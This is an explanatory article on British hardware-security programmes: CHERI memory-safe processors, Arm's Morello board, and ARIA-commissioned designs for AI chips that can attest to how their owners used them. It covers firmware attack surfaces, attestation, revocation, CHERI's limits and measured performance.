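# British government hardware-security programmes and AI chips: Digital Security by Design and ARIA

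## Background: firmware, memory errors and guarantees about AI chips

Digital Security by Design was a British government programme that ran from 2019 to 2025 and paid for processors that enforce memory protection in hardware. The processors use CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), an extension to a processor's instruction set that replaces plain memory addresses with protected pointers. The programme's main product was Morello, an experimental processor and board that the chip designer Arm released in 2022. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds work on trust between AI systems and on AI safety. It commissioned a design for AI chips that could prove how their owners have used them.

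The two lines of work overlap in firmware, the low-level code that starts a chip or board and runs beneath the operating system. An outsider can trust an AI chip's reports about itself only if they trust the firmware that produces them. Many known attacks on firmware exploit memory errors, which CHERI's designers set out to stop.

### Firmware in an AI server

Firmware gives low-level control over a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute. An AI server has many separate pieces of firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, lists over twenty separately versioned items for a single machine, including the power supplies, the drives and the switches between the chips. Intel, Broadcom,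 Samsung and Micron all make parts on the list, so no single company wrote all the code.

Four of these places matter most here. The first is the AI accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors beside the arithmetic units, and some of these processors run a management unit that can access everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The second is the host processor, an ordinary CPU that feeds programs and data to the accelerators and has its own start-up firmware. The third is the network card, which carries traffic between accelerators in different servers and can also read accelerator memory directly. The fourth is the board controller, or baseboard management controller,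 a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to monitor temperatures and power draw, change settings and install firmware remotely. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, it works independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down.

Whoever controls this code can falsify what the machine reports. Suppose an auditor asks how much power a server drew last night. A sensor takes the reading, and the board controller's firmware collects it and sends it over the network. Someone who has replaced that firmware can make it send a different number. Programs on the host cannot catch the substitution if they get their figures from the same controller. A GPU's own count of the operations it has performed can be falsified in the same way. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports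 US government guidance that ordinary security tools, such as anti-malware suites, are ineffective against a compromised board controller.

### A read past the end of a buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for some data. Suppose a program stores a message in a 16-byte buffer, and a password sits right after it in memory. A remote user asks for the message back and states its length. If the user says 16, the program returns the message. If the user says 64 and the programmer forgot to check that number, the program reads 64 bytes from the start of the buffer and returns the message plus the 48 bytes after it, including the password. The program doesn't crash, and the user can repeat the request.

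This works because in C and C++, the languages of most firmware, a pointer is normally just a number that gives an address. Conventional hardware typically protects memory only in whole pages, and the password is on the same page as the message. Heartbleed was this kind of over-read, which researchers found in 2014 in a very widely used encryption library. US agencies link it to the theft of millions of hospital patient records, according to Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025).

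Writing past the end of a buffer can be worse, because the overwritten bytes may determine what the program does next. A program can also keep using memory after releasing it, when that memory may hold other data. NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) classifies these mistakes as memory safety vulnerabilities. A program is memory safe if it reads and writes only the memory it was given, and only until that memory is released.

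*CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025), a policy paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), attributes 70% of ongoing vulnerabilities to memory errors, citing Google and Microsoft. Those companies counted flaws in their own products, which contain a lot of C and C++, so the share elsewhere may differ. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* credits CHERI with blocking up to 70% of the most common cyberattacks. The share of flaws caused by memory errors doesn't support that claim, because many attacks start with a stolen password and need no memory error.

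One remedy is to write software in a language that checks the bounds of every buffer. NSA (2025) recommends this and notes that organisations can make the change piece by piece. But a lot of old C and C++ will stay in service for years. CHERI moves the check into the processor. Each pointer carries the bounds of its buffer, so an attempt to read the seventeenth byte of the 16-byte buffer fails.

Firmware also contains memory errors. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers took apart a board-controller firmware package that is common in data centres. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. In one place, the firmware copied input from a login attempt into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, then immediately made a call through a pointer held in memory. Overlong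 input let the researchers run their own code without a password. This was easy because standard defences such as randomised memory layout were missing. In a separate attack through an exposed interface, they used the controller to rewrite the host's start-up settings and turn off the check on which code the host may load. The vendor, American Megatrends, has since issued patches.

Some of the 18 flaws were not memory errors. For instance, the firmware stored the keys to its encrypted passwords beside the passwords, which a bounds check would not prevent.

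### What a believable claim about a chip needs

A company may want to show a rival government that a certain group of chips has not trained any model using more than an agreed amount of computation. Petrie and Aarne give 25 design goals for a system that could support such claims. Many concern cost, cooling and delivery dates. Those that affect whether the government can believe the claim reduce to six conditions, and a failure in any of them can make the claim unconvincing.

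The measurement has to be correct at its source. A checking device could monitor the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, internal counters or power use. Power use is hard to fake without physically changing the machine, but it is only indirect evidence of what the chip computed. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour several independent sources, since someone cheating would have to falsify all of them consistently.

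Next, the code that turns measurements into a claim has to be the code that everyone agreed on. The usual tool is secure boot, which depends on a root of trust, a small, protected part of the chip that holds keys. At power-on, it checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware. If the signature is good, that firmware runs, and the checks continue along the chain to the operating system, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, so that nobody can reinstall an old signed version with known security flaws.

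Secure boot checks code only when it loads, a limit that matters a good deal for the British work. A properly signed program with a memory error passes the check, and an attacker can take it over later while it runs. An attacker with physical access to the board can also make a bad signature pass by disturbing the supply voltage during the check, unless the chip has defences against this.

A device signs its reports with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Anyone who copies the private key can sign any report, on any machine. The key must therefore be inaccessible even to the chip's owner, who has the machine and a motive to forge reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) requires that the party under inspection can neither read nor overwrite the key without leaving evidence. If the buffer example involved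 a signing key instead of a password, one careless read would break that condition. Real products have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop defeated Intel's certified security module in 2020.

With sound code and a safe key, the device can produce a signed report about what hardware it is and what code it is running. Engineers call this attestation. It typically goes like this:

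1. During start-up, the device computes a hash of each piece of firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the device's owner cannot replay an old report.
3. The device signs the number together with the fingerprints.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions.

Baker and colleagues describe extending this to AI work, with chips signing certificates that a given model came from particular code and data. A report of either kind covers only what the device measured. Many servers carry a standard security chip for attestation, but that chip does not necessarily collect anything about the board controller, according to US guidance quoted by Industrial Cyber. An owner could also delete an awkward certificate or never make one. Baker and colleagues sketch a version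 of secure boot that nobody can switch off, which would force each chip to log all its work.

Physical tampering is a concern in nearly any such scheme because the party making the claim usually owns the building that houses the chips. A casing can be tamper-evident, so that a later inspection reveals interference, or it can respond to tampering by wiping the keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think evidence of tampering is enough for claims about past use. A promise about future use needs a casing that responds to tampering, because otherwise the owner could openly break the mechanism and keep using the chip.

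Finally, outsiders have to be able to inspect the design. A phone buyer largely trusts the phone's maker, but a rival state has no reason to trust the maker of an AI chip, or the firms that fabricate it and supply its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) names NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would have to be free of suspicion. Publishing the design helps, especially if both sides can compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Open-source processors exist but are far slower than AI accelerators, which is one reason to put the checking in a small separate processor, as ARIA's commissioned design does.

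In July 2025, Baker and colleagues doubted that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the silicon are generally permanent. They calculated that replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Why rivals might want such claims

Major states compete over AI and do not want to restrain themselves without assurance that the others are doing the same. Inspections thorough enough to provide that assurance could expose military and commercial secrets and so help a rival advance faster. A neutral inspector would solve the problem, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find one that every major power would accept. A chip could stand in for the inspector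 by signing a statement that an agreed limit has been kept and revealing nothing else.

Security features of this sort also have more everyday uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that a seller who could verify how customers use exported chips might not need blanket bans on countries. Companies also want outsiders to test their models without seeing the models. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations using such features with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

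It is less clear how much an actual treaty would rely on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four included on-chip verification, while seven included on-site inspectors. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less hardware, and attestation is no use on a chip that nobody knows about. Petrie and colleagues raise a different limit, which is that a chip searching software for vulnerabilities performs the same computation whether its user means to repair or exploit them. They also accept that if the main states trusted each other enough, simpler methods might make special hardware unnecessary.

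### Who paid for what

- **From 2010:** DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, supported the development of CHERI at the research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge. Work with Arm began in 2014, according to the researchers' account on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog.
- **2019 to 2025:** UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, ran Digital Security by Design with £70 million and later a further £13.5 million, alongside money from industry. UKRI's *Digital security by design* now lists the programme as complete.
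- **April 2025:** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues completed the reports on AI chip guarantees that ARIA had commissioned.
- **From May 2025:** DSIT announced follow-on support for CHERI chips and their first customers. A competition for chip makers opened on 14 May, as Innovate UK Business Connect's *Contracts for Innovation* records. It eventually awarded almost £15 million to three companies, and five software and tools projects received another £6.1 million.
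- **April 2026:** DSIT was still committed to "the next phase of adoption", in the words of its head of cyber innovation policy, Finn (2026), in *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*.

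## How CHERI capabilities protect memory

Engineers call CHERI's protected pointers capabilities. Each one carries bounds and permissions, which the hardware checks on every use, and software cannot forge it.

Engineers built capability machines in the 1960s and 1970s, long before CHERI, but their complex instruction sets made them poor targets for compilers (Woodruff, 2014, *CHERI*). A 1994 design from MIT fitted capabilities into a simple, fast instruction set, but required converting all the software on the system. Woodruff's processor, an early version of CHERI, could run existing programs unchanged beside new ones that used capabilities.

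### What a capability contains

A capability is twice as wide as an ordinary pointer, taking 128 bits on a 64-bit machine and 64 bits on a 32-bit machine. It also has a one-bit tag, which the hardware stores separately, so engineers write the sizes as 128+1 and 64+1.

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Address | The place in memory where the pointer currently points (half of the 128 or 64 bits) |
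| Bounds | The lowest and highest addresses the pointer may reach, in compressed form |
| Permissions | Whether the pointer may read, write or execute what it points to |
| Object type | Whether the capability is sealed, which makes it temporarily unusable |
| Tag | Whether the other fields form a valid capability or are just data |

CHERI hardware compresses the bounds because storing them as two full addresses would make the pointer far too big. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024), an overview by the technology's developers, rules out pointers four times the normal size as too slow. A pointer's address and its bounds are usually close together, so most of their leading digits are the same and the hardware can store those digits once. The format described in *Mon CHÉRI* (Gülmez, Englund and colleagues, 2024) fits both bounds into a total of 28 bits.

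The compression works like floating-point notation and loses precision as objects get bigger. Bounds for a small buffer are exact, but bounds for a very large one can fall only on certain round addresses. The memory allocator (the code that assigns memory to objects) therefore has to align a large object and pad it with unused space. Otherwise the bounds might include part of a neighbouring object.

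Programmers get these protections mostly by recompiling their code. The compiler turns every C or C++ pointer into a capability, including ones the programmer never sees, such as the return address, where execution resumes after a function finishes. Moore (2025) writes in *About CHERI* that the program counter, which tracks the next instruction, also becomes a capability. In a hybrid mode, only the pointers that a programmer has marked become capabilities. This helps with old code, but the unmarked pointers remain plain numbers without their own bounds.

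### How the tag works

A 64-bit machine has one tag for every 16 bytes of memory, the size of one capability. Programs have no address for the tag, so they cannot write to it as they would to ordinary memory. The tag travels with the data through registers and caches. In main memory, a chip can keep tags in the spare bits that some memory provides for error correction, or in a reserved region that a tag controller manages. Small chips can store tags beside the data.

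Special instructions copy a capability together with its tag. An ordinary write to any of the 16 bytes clears the tag. Trying to read, write or jump through the untagged value later causes an exception, or trap, in which the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the operating system. An attacker who sends a program 128 bits that exactly match a valid capability has sent only data, because the network doesn't carry the tag.

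*Architectural rules for capability use*, part of CTSRD-CHERI's documentation, sets out two rules for valid capabilities, provenance validity and monotonicity. Provenance validity means that every usable capability is derived from another valid one through permitted operations. Monotonicity means that a new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than its parent. When the machine starts, the hardware gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. The firmware passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to programs.

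Firmware therefore starts with all the authority, and CHERI protects the machine only if the early code divides that authority up properly. An operating system must also divide up its authority properly. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD adapted to CHERI. Its kernel, the privileged core of the system, has a routine that returns a capability for all physical memory. The developers had switched 107 of the routine's 401 uses to a version limited to a single page. Morello also has an instruction that lets privileged code, and no other code, set tags directly.

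### A worked example

Suppose the 16-byte buffer from the previous section occupies addresses 4096 to 4111, and a password is stored right after it, starting at 4112. The allocator holds a capability for one megabyte starting at 4096.

1. The program asks for 16 bytes. The allocator derives a new capability from its own, with a lower bound of 4096 and an upper bound of 4112, the first address out of reach. It keeps permission to read and write and drops permission to execute. The tag is 1.
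2. The program reads the byte at 4111. The tag is 1, the capability permits reading, and 4111 is within bounds, so the read succeeds.
3. A remote user asks for 64 bytes, and the program fails to check the number. It reads the 16 bytes of the buffer and moves on to 4112. The hardware compares 4112 with the upper bound and traps before the program gets any of the password.
4. An attacker who can run some code in the program tries to stretch the bounds to 64 bytes. That would break monotonicity, so the result has a tag of 0 and is useless as a pointer.
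5. The program has saved its capability in memory, at addresses 8000 to 8015. Another bug lets the attacker write ordinary numbers there, and they replace the stored address with 4112. The write succeeds but clears the tag. The next use of the pointer traps.

In step 3 the hardware blocks the read, not the pointer's move past the end of the buffer. C programs often move a pointer slightly outside its buffer and then bring it back, and CHERI allows this as long as the program doesn't access memory through the pointer while it is outside.

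If the buffer and the password were two fields of one data structure, the over-read would succeed, because by default the bounds cover the whole structure. A compiler option can set bounds around each field, but it breaks a common C idiom in which code uses a pointer to a field to find the structure that contains it.

Bounds can also be too loose because an allocator never set them properly. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, by the Microsoft researchers Joly and Amar (2021), reports this problem in a CHERI version of the JavaScript engine from the WebKit browser project. The engine's own allocator for JavaScript objects gave out capabilities covering 16 kilobytes, so a program could read from one object into the next without a trap. The CHERI team fixed this in a development version.

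### Sealed capabilities and compartments

Software on a CHERI processor can access only the memory for which it holds capabilities, or for which it can load capabilities from memory it can already access. A programmer can use this to divide a program into compartments, each of which can access only the memory and functions for which it has been given capabilities. The programmer confines a piece of code by controlling which capabilities it holds when it starts.

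But compartments have to call each other. For example, a device's network code might call the code that installs updates. The update code needs its own private data, which the network code must not touch. Narrowing can't give the update code access to that data, because the network code would have to pass on access it doesn't have.

Sealing solves the problem because no code can read memory through a sealed capability or change the capability until a permitted operation unseals it. The network code can hold a sealed capability for the update code but can use it only to make the call. The processor unseals the capability as it jumps, and the update code begins at its proper starting point with access to its own data. This is a deliberate exception to monotonicity, since the running program gains access it didn't have before the jump. According to Gülmez and colleagues, the only other exception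 is trap handling.

CHERI also uses sealing inside compartments. The compiler seals function pointers and return addresses, so an attacker cannot alter one to redirect a program into the middle of a function. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker may still be able to replace one sealed return address with another valid one.

In their talk *CHERI*, Watson, Moore and colleagues (2024) give an example based on FreeRTOS, a small operating system for embedded devices. The developers put the network code, the update code and the application in separate compartments. An attacker who takes over the network code cannot reach the device's flash storage or the internals of the update code, but can still misuse anything the network compartment is allowed to access, for instance by sending false messages.

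Compartments matter because they can limit the damage from a bug that nobody has identified. Bounds checks defend against programmers' memory errors, but a compartment can also confine malicious code, provided the code hasn't been given too much access.

### Freed memory and revocation

Bounds don't help when a program keeps a pointer to memory it has released. Suppose the program in the example frees its buffer but keeps the capability. The allocator then gives addresses 4096 to 4111 to another part of the program, which stores a signing key there. The old capability still has a tag of 1 and bounds that cover the key, so a read through it would pass every check. Protection against such stale pointers is called temporal safety, while protection against access outside a buffer is called spatial safety.

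To disable a stale capability, a CHERI system must find each copy and clear its tag, a process called revocation (Nyman and Gülmez, 2026, *Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations*). The search is exact because tags distinguish real pointers from numbers that merely look like addresses. A central table with an entry for each piece of memory would let the system disable every pointer to that memory by deleting the entry, but CHERI's designers avoided tables because lookups slow a processor down.

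CheriBSD does it in three stages:

1. When a program frees memory, the allocator puts that memory in quarantine and does not reuse it.
2. The kernel sweeps through the program's memory and registers, clearing the tag of every capability that points into quarantine. It can skip pages that contain no capabilities.
3. After a complete sweep, the allocator makes the memory available again.

A stale pointer may keep working until the sweep reaches it, but it points only to the old buffer, because the allocator hasn't yet reallocated that memory.

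Early versions of the sweep had to halt the whole program for long periods. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) shortened the pauses with a load barrier. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the sweep hasn't reached, the processor traps and the kernel checks that page before the program continues. This lets the program run during most of the sweep, though it still has to stop briefly while the kernel inspects its registers. The quarantined memory can't be reused until the sweep finishes. CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for small microcontrollers, has so little memory that it can sweep often.

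Sources disagree on whether CHERI provides temporal safety. Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, a study from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, says that it does not and that there are no current plans to add it. But Watson, Chisnall and colleagues had reported in 2024 that CheriBSD 23.11 gave ordinary programs temporal safety, and CheriBSD's *Heap temporal memory safety* documents the feature in that release. Faily's statement about plans was therefore out of date.

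Faily is right about the processor on its own. The instruction set supplies tags, and some chips add features that speed up the sweep, but the protection exists only if the allocator and the operating system carry out revocation. It covers the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. It doesn't cover the stack, where functions keep their local variables, because programs create and discard these variables too often for quarantine to be practical. According to Li and colleagues, it doesn't cover static data either.

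CheriBSD's kernel also lacks revocation for its own memory. Li and colleagues doubt that a practical scheme is possible for the kernel, since it may allocate memory for every network packet. Support on other systems is recent. *MMU based revocation* (Kurd, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Codasip, which designs CHERI processors, was still porting the CheriBSD scheme to Linux. *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilities* (Shaw, 2026), a Codasip presentation on public vulnerability records, concluded that temporal safety needs to improve. A buyer of a CHERI device should therefore ask how its software handles freed memory, especially in firmware, which often runs without a full operating system.

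### What CHERI does not stop

Li and colleagues classified 439 published vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, with at least two people assessing each one. They judged that CHERI would fail to block 172 of them even with revocation.

Many of these were logic errors, in which the program does the wrong thing with memory it is allowed to use. In 36 cases the kernel allowed an action that its access rules should have forbidden. One Linux storage driver lacked a permission check, so any ordinary user could end other people's storage sessions without any pointer going out of bounds.

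Another 31 cases involved uninitialised memory. If a program receives a new 16-byte buffer and reads it before writing anything, the read is within bounds, but the buffer may still contain part of a key left by its previous owner. The usual remedy is to fill memory with zeros before handing it out, and CHERI's developers assume that software will do so. Kernels often skip this step to save time.

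Gülmez and colleagues propose enforcing the rule in hardware with "conditional capabilities", which contain an extra marker that records how far the program has written. For a new buffer at address 4096, the marker starts at 4096 and the program can't read anything. After the program writes eight bytes, the marker moves to 4104 and the program can read those eight. Once the marker reaches 4112, the capability behaves like a normal one. The design stores the marker in unused bits of the address, so the capability doesn't grow.

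A prototype caught every faulty program among more than 1,000 standard test cases for uninitialised variables. It raised six false alarms, all on programs that read uninitialised memory harmlessly. The extra checks slowed a modified processor by about 3.5%, on top of a similar slowdown from CHERI itself. These speed figures come from one small benchmark suite, so they are weak evidence about large programs.

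Type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another, is harder to rule out. For example, a program might read a customer's account number from the place where a different record holds a price. The capability is genuine and the access is within bounds, so CHERI's checks pass. Joly and Amar showed that attackers can still exploit such bugs on CHERI, although they must use existing pointers because they can't make new ones. CHERI does catch type confusion that leads to an out-of-bounds access. All 11 kernel flaws that Li and colleagues traced to C's improvised handling of mixed types led to an out-of-bounds access or the use of an invalid pointer.

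CHERI also offers no direct defence against side channels, which leak secrets through timing, power use or other by-products of computation. Its checks apply to a program's memory accesses, and an attacker can infer secrets from how long a legitimate calculation takes without making an illegal access.

A trap prevents the theft of the password but normally also ends the program, so an attacker can keep denying service by sending the same request after each restart. Ending the program is worthwhile for a web browser, but less so for a device that is supposed to keep reporting, unless the designers have confined the crash to one compartment and planned how to restart it. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a reliable crash counts as fixing a vulnerability.

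Of the kernel flaws that Li and colleagues count as blocked by CHERI, 60 involve invalid pointers, most commonly pointers to address zero. Using such a pointer often crashes an ordinary kernel too, so CHERI may change little in these cases. If those 60 were not counted as blocked, the share of kernel flaws that CHERI blocks would fall from 61% to 47% with revocation, and from 35% to 21% without it.

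### Two claims about 70%

UKRI's claim in the previous section used the 70% figure for memory errors to describe how much CHERI would stop. These are separate claims that rest on different studies.

The figure for memory errors comes largely from Microsoft. *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), a post from Microsoft's security response centre, reported that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a public identifier each year, crediting a conference talk by Microsoft engineer Matt Miller. The post argued for safer programming languages such as Rust and didn't mention CHERI.

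That share varies a lot between products and over time. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, cite a fall from 76% to 24% in Android between 2019 and 2024. In their own survey of open-source databases, memory errors accounted for 92 of 1,448 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. They used a language model to sort the reports and did not check its answers against a verified sample, so the 6.4% figure is a rough estimate.

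The best-known estimate of how many vulnerabilities CHERI would stop comes from a different Microsoft study, *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020). Joly, ElSherei and Amar assessed all the memory safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other measures, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. They counted a vulnerability as stopped if it would no longer need a security update.

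The other measures provide much of the protection. CheriBSD's default configuration at the time would have stopped about 31% of the flaws. Automatically initialising memory would have raised the total to more than 43%. Adding revocation would have raised it to at least 67%, assuming revocation caught 80% of the cases in which a program uses freed memory. The researchers analysed the effect of revocation on paper and didn't test it against each flaw.

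Li and colleagues examined all kinds of kernel vulnerabilities, so their percentages have a different base. They also compared CHERI with Rust, using 234 flaws from an earlier study of Linux device drivers.

| Study | Flaws examined | Stopped without revocation | Stopped with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joly and colleagues | Memory safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019 | About 31%, or over 43% with automatic initialisation | At least 67%, with automatic initialisation |
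| Li and colleagues | 439 Linux and FreeBSD kernel flaws of all kinds | 35% | 61% |
| Li and colleagues | 234 Linux driver flaws of all kinds | 38% | 70% (Rust: 84%) |

Rust did better on the drivers, but using it would mean rewriting them, whereas most drivers need only small changes for CHERI.

The two claims should stay separate because they imply that CHERI would stop well under 70% of a product's vulnerabilities. If memory errors are 70% of the vulnerabilities and CHERI stops two thirds of those, it stops about 47% of the total. In its default configuration, where it stops 31% of memory errors, it stops about 22% of the total. These results are only indicative, because Microsoft drew the 70% figure and the CHERI figures from different sets of flaws.

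CHERI's developers made a higher estimate in 2021, when they examined about six million lines of desktop software and estimated that CHERI would mitigate 73.8% of past vulnerabilities. That figure includes the benefit of compartments, which the team had designed on a whiteboard but not built. They also had to infer what each program was meant to defend against, because the projects had rarely documented it.

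## The Morello board: design, proof and measured cost

Arm built Morello to test CHERI in a modern high-performance chip. It adapted one of its server processors, had the chip made on a 7-nanometre process and began sending boards to researchers in January 2022.

### Why researchers needed a full-scale chip

Before Morello, researchers ran CHERI in software emulators or on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, a Cambridge and Arm report (Watson, Clarke et al., 2023), gives the speed of the FPGA versions as around 100 MHz. That was too slow for testing large software systems, such as a complete desktop or a server's full set of software. Morello runs at 2.5 GHz, about 25 times as fast.

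After five years of work on FPGAs, one question still open was whether CHERI would fit into a fast processor (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2022, *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*). Such processors work on many instructions at once and guess which ones will come next, so an extra check on every memory access might force the whole chip to run more slowly.

CHERI also faced a commercial deadlock. Chip makers had little reason to add it until software companies asked for it, and software companies couldn't judge its benefits without a chip. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* that a test on this scale was beyond academics and hard for a company to justify commercially. Digital Security by Design paid part of the cost to break the deadlock.

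### What Arm built

Arm based Morello on the Neoverse N1, a processor core that major cloud providers use in their servers. The Morello chip measures 109.9 square millimetres and has four modified N1 cores and a graphics processor, and the board has 16 gigabytes of memory. By 2023 Arm had delivered around 450 boards to about 50 institutions, according to *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, 2023).

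Arm widened the registers to 129 bits, enough for a capability and its tag, and added a tag to every 16 bytes in the caches. It also changed the memory controllers and the wiring between the cores to carry tags along with the data. Arm built two ways of storing tags in main memory so that researchers could compare them. One uses a reserved region that takes up just under 1% of memory, and the other uses the error-correction bits.

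On every memory access, the processor must decompress the capability's bounds and compare them with the address. Morello does this while it calculates the address and looks up the data's physical location, so the check doesn't delay the access. The chip reached its target speed of 2.5 GHz. Its cores and caches are less than 6% larger than those in the design Arm compared them with. The true increase may be slightly larger, because that design still supported 32-bit programs and Morello doesn't.

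Work on the specification began in mid-2019, and Arm finalised the chip's physical design in May 2021 (Inskip, 2022, *Creating the Morello Technology Demonstrator*). Because the schedule was tight, the designers left much of the N1 as it was. They didn't widen the paths to memory, for example, so storing a pair of capabilities takes two clock cycles, compared with one for a pair of ordinary pointers. They also included features that a commercial chip might drop, such as several competing ways to switch between compartments.

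Morello can run ordinary 64-bit Arm software, and Arm's engineers booted Ubuntu, Android 11 and Windows 11 on it. Arm adapted the Clang compiler so developers could recompile programs for CHERI, and CheriBSD was running on development boards within weeks of the first chips arriving. Arm also released open-source firmware for starting the board. Two small control processors manage the chip, and Arm took them from an earlier board, apparently without adding capabilities.

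Watson, Clarke and colleagues estimate that by September 2023, more than 70 companies, universities and government bodies had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code, including nearly 10,000 software packages. Work on the Chromium browser was still under way.

### The proof about the instruction set

A mistake in an instruction set is worse than a mistake in one chip, because every chip built to the specification will contain it, and a software update probably can't fix it. Testing can cover only some of the programs that might run. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Arm therefore proved mathematically that Morello's instruction set has CHERI's central security property, and a computer checked the proof.

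The property, called reachable capability monotonicity, applies the monotonicity rule to every capability a program can reach: those in its registers, those it can load from memory using them, and so on. Under the theorem, no sequence of instructions, including code supplied by an attacker, can add authority to this set. The guarantee lasts until control passes to other code through an exception or a call to a sealed capability.

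The researchers started from Arm's own specification, 62,000 lines in a language that computers can execute. They translated it automatically into 210,000 lines for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. Reasoning about every possible program at once would have been unmanageable, so they broke the problem into facts about single instructions:

1. Any capability that an instruction writes to a register must follow by permitted operations from the capabilities it was given. The only exceptions are the deliberate transfers of control.
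2. Any memory access must have the authority of a capability with suitable bounds and permissions.
3. If every instruction obeys these rules, so does any sequence of instructions.

Software generated about 37,000 lines of the proof and people wrote 8,600, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. Automatic generation let the team keep up with Arm's weekly changes to the specification. They found three errors that would have broken the property, and Arm fixed them before sending the design for manufacture. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months in total, after a similar amount of preparation, which is a small effort for a processor that may stay in use for many years.

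The proof covers the specification and not the circuit, so the chip could still contain a mistake that the specification doesn't. Bauereiss and colleagues tested the specification's translation into Isabelle but didn't prove it correct, and they left out the effects of several cores sharing memory. The specification also doesn't describe timing or power use, so the theorem can't rule out side channels. This matters in practice because Morello has no specific defence against Spectre-type attacks, which extract secrets from the work a processor does based on a wrong guess.

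The theorem also holds only if some of the software is trustworthy. It assumes that the mapping from programs' addresses to physical memory stays fixed, but the operating system controls that mapping and could change it. The theorem also assumes that the privileged instructions for creating capabilities are turned off and that nobody has attached an external debugger. An AI chip's owner could well try to attach one, so designers would have to block debugger access separately.

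Monotonicity alone doesn't show that a compartment protects its private data from hostile code, because that also depends on how the compartment's own code behaves. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) extends the work with a proof about the secure encapsulation of software components on Morello.

### How much of the slowdown comes from CHERI

Watson, Clarke and colleagues measured Morello's speed with seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks. These included a data compressor, a video encoder and a Go player. The researchers ran them on an FPGA copy of Morello, which let them change the circuit and measure again. The copy ran at roughly 10 MHz and took about a week to run the programs on the suite's medium-sized inputs. The researchers counted clock cycles instead of seconds, so the slow clock doesn't distort the comparison.

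The researchers compared several ways of compiling the same programs. Hybrid mode, with ordinary 64-bit pointers, was the baseline. In pure-capability mode, every pointer is a capability. A third mode, which they call the benchmark ABI, keeps these wider pointers but uses ordinary addresses to jump between pieces of code. It gives up some of CHERI's protection and is useful only for measurement.

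| Processor design | Compilation mode | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Morello as released | Pure-capability | 28.0% |
| Morello as released | Benchmark | 15.0% |
| With a faster check on stores | Benchmark | 7.4% |
| With a larger store queue as well | Benchmark | 5.7% |
| Same improved design | Ordinary code with pointers padded to 128 bits | 1.8% to 3.0% |

The drop from 28% to 15% comes from avoiding a weakness in branch prediction. A fast processor predicts where a program will jump and starts work there early. In CHERI a jump can also change the bounds on the code that may run. Morello doesn't predict the new bounds, so later instructions sometimes have to wait for them, particularly after short functions and calls between libraries. Grisenthwaite and colleagues say a commercial processor would need to predict the bounds or assume that they stay the same. Predicting them in full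 would take significant chip area.

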